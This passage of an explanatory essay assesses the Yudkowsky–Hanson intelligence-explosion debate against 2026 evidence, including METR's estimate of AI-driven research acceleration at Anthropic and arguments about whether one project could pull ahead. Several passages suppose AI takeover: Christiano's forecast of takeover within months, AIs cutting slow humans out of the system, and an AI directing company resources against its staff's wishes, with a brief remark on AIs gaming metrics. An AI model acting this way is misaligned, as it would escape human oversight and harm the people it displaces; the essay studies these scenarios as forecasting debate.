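GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), written by a group of AI researchers, economists and company scientists, examines these obstacles. It argues that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI and that, since AI can be copied, automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. It judges from "preliminary evidence" that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate, and could compress years of progress into months or less. According to Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*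 (2026), the group also said that such an explosion was far from certain, and that a shortage of computing power or the length of training runs might prevent it. The group included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, so by 2026 Yudkowsky's loop had support from prominent members of the profession whose opinion Hanson had cited against it.

### Inside the laboratories

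AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the most detailed attempt. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude, its own model, examined how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude grader rated that work on a six-point scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude counted as leading work if it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. By this measure it led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

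These figures are shares of work, so they are weak evidence about speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else went at the old pace, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The figures also rely on Claude grading itself. Staff estimates of their own productivity are no more reliable. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, reported by The Decoder, the median answer was that the latest model had raised output fourfold, but Anthropic itself thought the real figure was lower.

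The best attempt to measure speed came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a part when it began. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the result. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the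 next year.

The headline estimate is shaky, since it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices of method and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The analysis of bottlenecks, which is the most important part for this dispute, was among the redactions, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

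The blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), proposed a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and nobody attributed that to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's speedup came late in 2025 and looks similar, with one sudden doubling followed by a roughly steady pace. Perhaps Anthropic simply adopted the same technique later. If so, its pace should now hold steady, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it keep rising. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which is happening.

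### From a doubling to an explosion

If METR's figure is right, we can learn something from it about the muting effects as well as the loop. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, broke it down in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the effect of labour goes as its square root, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required multiple to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at twelve. Cotra stresses that this is like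 giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Yudkowsky had drawn much the same distinction in 2013.

On Cotra's rough figures, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress. If that ratio held, GovAI's jump from thousands of researchers to millions would speed progress up about eightfold. That would compress a decade of progress into fifteen months, but it would not bring a foom in a week. Cotra concludes, more alarmingly, that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

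The technology writer Ramez Naam quantified Hanson's objection six weeks before METR reported. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He argued that ideas get harder to find and that laboratories need exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace. He also saw no signs of acceleration, a claim that is harder to defend after METR's result. The doubled pace doesn't refute his main claim, though, because the laboratories were still adding chips and staff. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep going after those stopped growing, and no laboratory has tried that.

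Others moved sharply the other way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said in November that progress would soon be very rapid and that AI might take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he predicted that AI good at AI research would make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, about six years' worth. He thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, but he expects this speedup because AI research is unusually easy to check. A model's error in predicting text it has not seen can be measured as a single number, and a method that lowers it often helps elsewhere too. Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that most of the work is choosing measures an AI can't game.

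Patel's sixfold pace is three times what METR measured at Anthropic, and by Cotra's ratio, reaching it would take nearly four hundred times as much research labour as before. Copies of an AI might supply that much, but it is much less clear whether they would have enough computing power for their experiments. Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited stretch can prove or rule out a later explosion, because growth may strengthen or give out after the stretch measured.

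## Local: can one project leave the rest of the world behind?

Even a very fast intelligence explosion could advance many projects at once. Hanson listed his doubts about the speed of Yudkowsky's scenario in "Wrapping Up", posted three days before "What Core Argument?", and then wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

Hanson asked readers to imagine a large community of AI developers with paying customers. In this scenario, the developers mostly follow common architectural standards, and architecture makes little difference. Their AIs improve mainly by accumulating content that other systems can also use. The AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but no project could easily get far ahead, because its rivals would use most of the same parts. Hanson expected leaks to narrow any gap that opened. Developers who feared coming second could also exchange shares,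 so each would profit from a rival's success.

Hanson had stipulated that architecture matters little, so his argument was not a proof. He therefore went on to ask how much architecture does matter and how quickly anyone could find new insights about it.

### Twenty insights

Suppose that a project finds twenty deep insights in a row. Each makes its system twice as effective, which is just enough help to find the next. The total gain is

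2^20 = 1,048,576,

or about a millionfold. Hanson thought this "nowhere near enough", and for the scenario as he understood it he was right, since a rise of twenty orders of magnitude would take about 66 such insights. But a million is six orders of magnitude, the most that Yudkowsky allowed, a few days later, for the climb from an AI's critical point to nanotechnology. If the two men meant roughly the same thing by effectiveness, Hanson had described a sequence long enough for the foom he was arguing against.

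In their 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, though he said only one or two might be important. For ten insights to raise a system's ability by six orders of magnitude, each would have to quadruple it. To reach Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude, each would have to multiply it by a hundred.

Hanson doubted that anyone would find such a sequence. In the AI research he had looked at, he had seen a few architectural ideas endlessly recombined, and systems short of content that academics had little incentive to collect. Yudkowsky put much more weight on deep insights, but in another exchange he distinguished the question of whether they exist from that of how soon a group of a given size will find them. A local explosion also requires a single project to find most of the insights and keep them to itself, since twenty insights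 found and published by twenty laboratories would help everybody.

### Ahead of one another, or ahead of people

Yudkowsky replied to "Wrapping Up" that Hanson had left out the weak point in his own case. He said it was much easier to argue that AIs won't leave one another behind than that AIs as a group won't leave humans behind. If AIs did leave humans behind, and had no built-in concern for them, cutting the slow and defenceless humans out of the system would be "a trivial coordination problem". Hanson answered that large-scale coordination depends on institutions such as property rights, which AIs would need to keep the peace among themselves and could not easily preserve while exterminating humans. He also asked why an AI should be purely selfish just because nobody had designed it to be friendly.

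History only partly supports Hanson's answer. Colonial powers often kept their agreements with one another while taking land from people who could not enforce theirs. The exchange also implies that locality matters less than either man's posts suggest. Even if Hanson is right that no single project will win, people could still lose control of the world to many AIs at once.

### Hanson's later case

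In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010), Hanson compared minds to cities. The parts of a city depend on one another in so many ways that nobody knows enough to redesign it all at once, so cities improve gradually. He expected the same of minds, and denied that there was any "super mind theory" that would bring vast gains in one step.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* is more precise than his 2008 posts about the scenario he was rejecting. In a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, one AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny by global standards, then pull ahead because they find a big innovation in software architecture.

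By 2019 Hanson was framing the question in terms of "lumpiness", meaning how far progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he offered two kinds of evidence that progress is not very lumpy. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. And the biggest jumps in the performance of the world's best locomotive since about 1800 make up only a small part of the total gain. He accepted that AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, was a lump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast looks far too long now that Claude, by Anthropic's own measure, leads about a quarter of the company's model-development work.

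The locomotives are much better evidence about sudden jumps than about locality. The record for the world's best engine could rise smoothly even if one firm built every record-setting engine. To learn whether one maker could leave the others behind, we would need to know how far behind the second-best engine was.

Hanson came closer to that question in 2023 in *AI Risk, Again*. He granted that the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably came, in a sense, from a single innovation, but large parts of the relevant world had grown together each time. For a foom, one venture would have to prevent all the others from using its key innovation during its explosive growth. It would also have to coordinate its own parts while being more powerful than the rest of the world combined. A reader replied to the point about coordination that training adjusts every part of a neural network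 towards one objective, whereas a chief executive can't adjust employees' minds that way. That reply seems fair for a single network but weaker for a million copies working on different tasks.

Hanson's main reason for doubt was still that ventures and innovations have so far been small compared with the world economy. But the difficulty of keeping a key innovation private gives him a stronger argument, because that difficulty would remain even if somebody found a big insight.

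In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, the host of a podcast on AI risk, Hanson put the chance of doom below 1%. That figure depends heavily on what counts as doom, because he expects artificial descendants to eventually replace biological humans and does not consider that a disaster. He does not seem to have published a reassessment of takeoff in 2025 or 2026.

### Whose predictions did better?

In 2023 a writer on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, went through the ebook to see which man had predicted better. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* covers only questions on which the next fifteen years produced strong evidence, and mostly ones where the two had stated their views more than once. For each, the writer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

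| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help other projects? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| What drives progress more? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |
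| Can a good architecture do without human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |

The writer put Hanson slightly ahead overall and warned that the sample was small. The choice and wording of the questions also leave plenty of room for judgement. But Hanson came out ahead on the two questions that bear most directly on locality, which were about sharing knowledge and sharing improvements.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that every AI project had its own incompatible design. He thought that even two AIs with the same architecture would each form their own concept of an apple and build further thoughts on it "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many different forms and then settle on one. AI did settle on one, the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It became the standard for language models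 and spread to images and speech. The transformer was a large architectural insight of the kind Yudkowsky expected, but its discoverers did not leave everyone else behind.

Several commenters rejected the scoring on this point. They said that developers usually train each new language model from scratch, and that an adjustment that improves one model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) is useless to a different model. Averaging two models' weights can combine what they know, but only if the models started from the same weights and shared the early part of their training. Other commenters replied that there are easier ways to pass on knowledge, such as training one model on another's outputs.

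The objection is sound for weights, and it helps Yudkowsky if an AI improves itself mainly by adjusting its own weights. It helps him much less if the AI discovers better training methods, as a research team does, because people can write those methods down and rivals can use them on their own models. A trained model is also a file, so anyone who steals it gets the whole mind without having to translate anything. The main barrier between today's projects is therefore secrecy, whereas Yudkowsky's 2008 argument relied on incompatible designs.

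People disagreed just as much about the scoring on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. One commenter defended scoring the point for Hanson with figures for 2012 to 2020. Over that period, better algorithms made training about 44 times as efficient, while the computation used in the largest training runs rose more than ten-thousandfold. Another replied that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers than with today's chips, because most of the delay came from working out what to try. Yudkowsky later attributed the heavy use of computing power to researchers' limitations rather than to a basic fact about computer science.

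He may be right that a cleverer designer could manage with far less computation. But a project that needs enormous amounts of it has to raise money, sell products and buy equipment that other people can see, so it can't easily start as a small, unnoticed team. One commenter counted this as a clear win for Hanson, and the arrival of very general AI, sooner than most people expected, as an equally clear win for Yudkowsky, which seems fairer than declaring one overall winner.

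### What each man got wrong

Yudkowsky has claimed that history favoured him over Hanson. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games. Within days it had passed what people had learned over centuries. The accumulated human content that Hanson thought important had turned out to be unnecessary in this case. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without much content. Language models were later evidence for Hanson's view, since developers train them on a large fraction of everything people have written.

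Yudkowsky later cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence for his side. A simple design had learned to do many different things, and he said that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued against Hanson. The LessWrong writer searched the ebook for the prediction behind this claim and couldn't find a clear statement of it. In 2021 Yudkowsky also acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He was admitting an error and claiming a victory on the same evidence, which is consistent if Hanson had erred further in the same direction.

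Hanson was wrong about how AI would be designed. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" that people could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He also expected AIs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has also advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes the em scenario behind much of his thinking less relevant.

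But these errors do not make an explosion more likely to be local. Hanson was right that content would matter, but it did not accumulate slowly, piece by piece, as he expected. A model with a simple architecture could learn from a large part of human writing in one training run, and any company with enough chips could train such a model. So content slowed AI much less than Hanson had supposed, but it helped keep the leading projects close together.

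### The leading companies in 2026

The AI race in December 2026 looks more like the community Hanson imagined than the lone project Yudkowsky did. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are nearly level. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from China and are some months behind.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers stay close to the leader. Hobbyists were already doing this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The copy is usually imperfect, but it costs far less than repeating all the leader's research, and the leader can't fully prevent copying while selling access to the model. The customers in Hanson's argument therefore matter as much as the shared standards, because a company that makes its money from its AI has to let other people use it.

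The companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, and the gaps between private models may be larger than the small gaps between public ones. Computing power is also concentrated in a few firms, so a laboratory that learns a competitor's method may still lack the chips to use it on the same scale. Competitors can't copy a data centre as they could easily copy the knowledge and standards that mattered in Hanson's community.

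A lead of a few months also matters more as growth speeds up. If ability doubles every fifteen years, as the world economy does, a project three months ahead is about 1% more capable than its rival. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about eight thousand times. This is awkward for Hanson, who expected an economy that doubles every week to month and thought the leading em project might get about a year ahead. With monthly doubling, a project that kept a year's lead would be 4,096 times as capable as its nearest rival.

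Hanson could reply that rivals would catch up faster too, and that the leader has to wait for its own training runs. The outcome would then depend on whether it takes longer to copy a discovery or to make the next one. Copying currently seems quick enough to keep several companies in the race. If AI did most of the research and a company kept its best models to itself, discoveries might come faster while copying became harder.

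### One AI, one company or a few

Yudkowsky had little reason to distinguish one AI's lead from one project's lead, since his project was a small team whose AI would soon outgrow it. A large company, by contrast, runs many copies of several models, and its staff decide what to build and who may use it. Anthropic's lead would become Claude's only if the AI could direct the company's resources without the staff or against their wishes.

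Hanson was arguing against the idea that a single project could start out tiny and overtake everyone. His argument has less force against a company that is already large. A firm with a thousandth of the world's productive capacity, on the broad measure Hanson used for his twenty orders of magnitude, could match the rest of the world after about ten doublings, whereas the project he had in mind needed 66. The amount of growth required would no longer be much of an objection, but the firm would still have to keep its rivals from growing at the same rate.

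Hanson's argument also allows for a few companies to pull ahead of everyone else together, as Western Europe did in his account of the Industrial Revolution. Such an explosion would not be local by Yudkowsky's definition. But if the companies' AIs had no concern for people, it could still end the way Yudkowsky warned of in his reply to "Wrapping Up", with AIs roughly level with one another and humans far behind.
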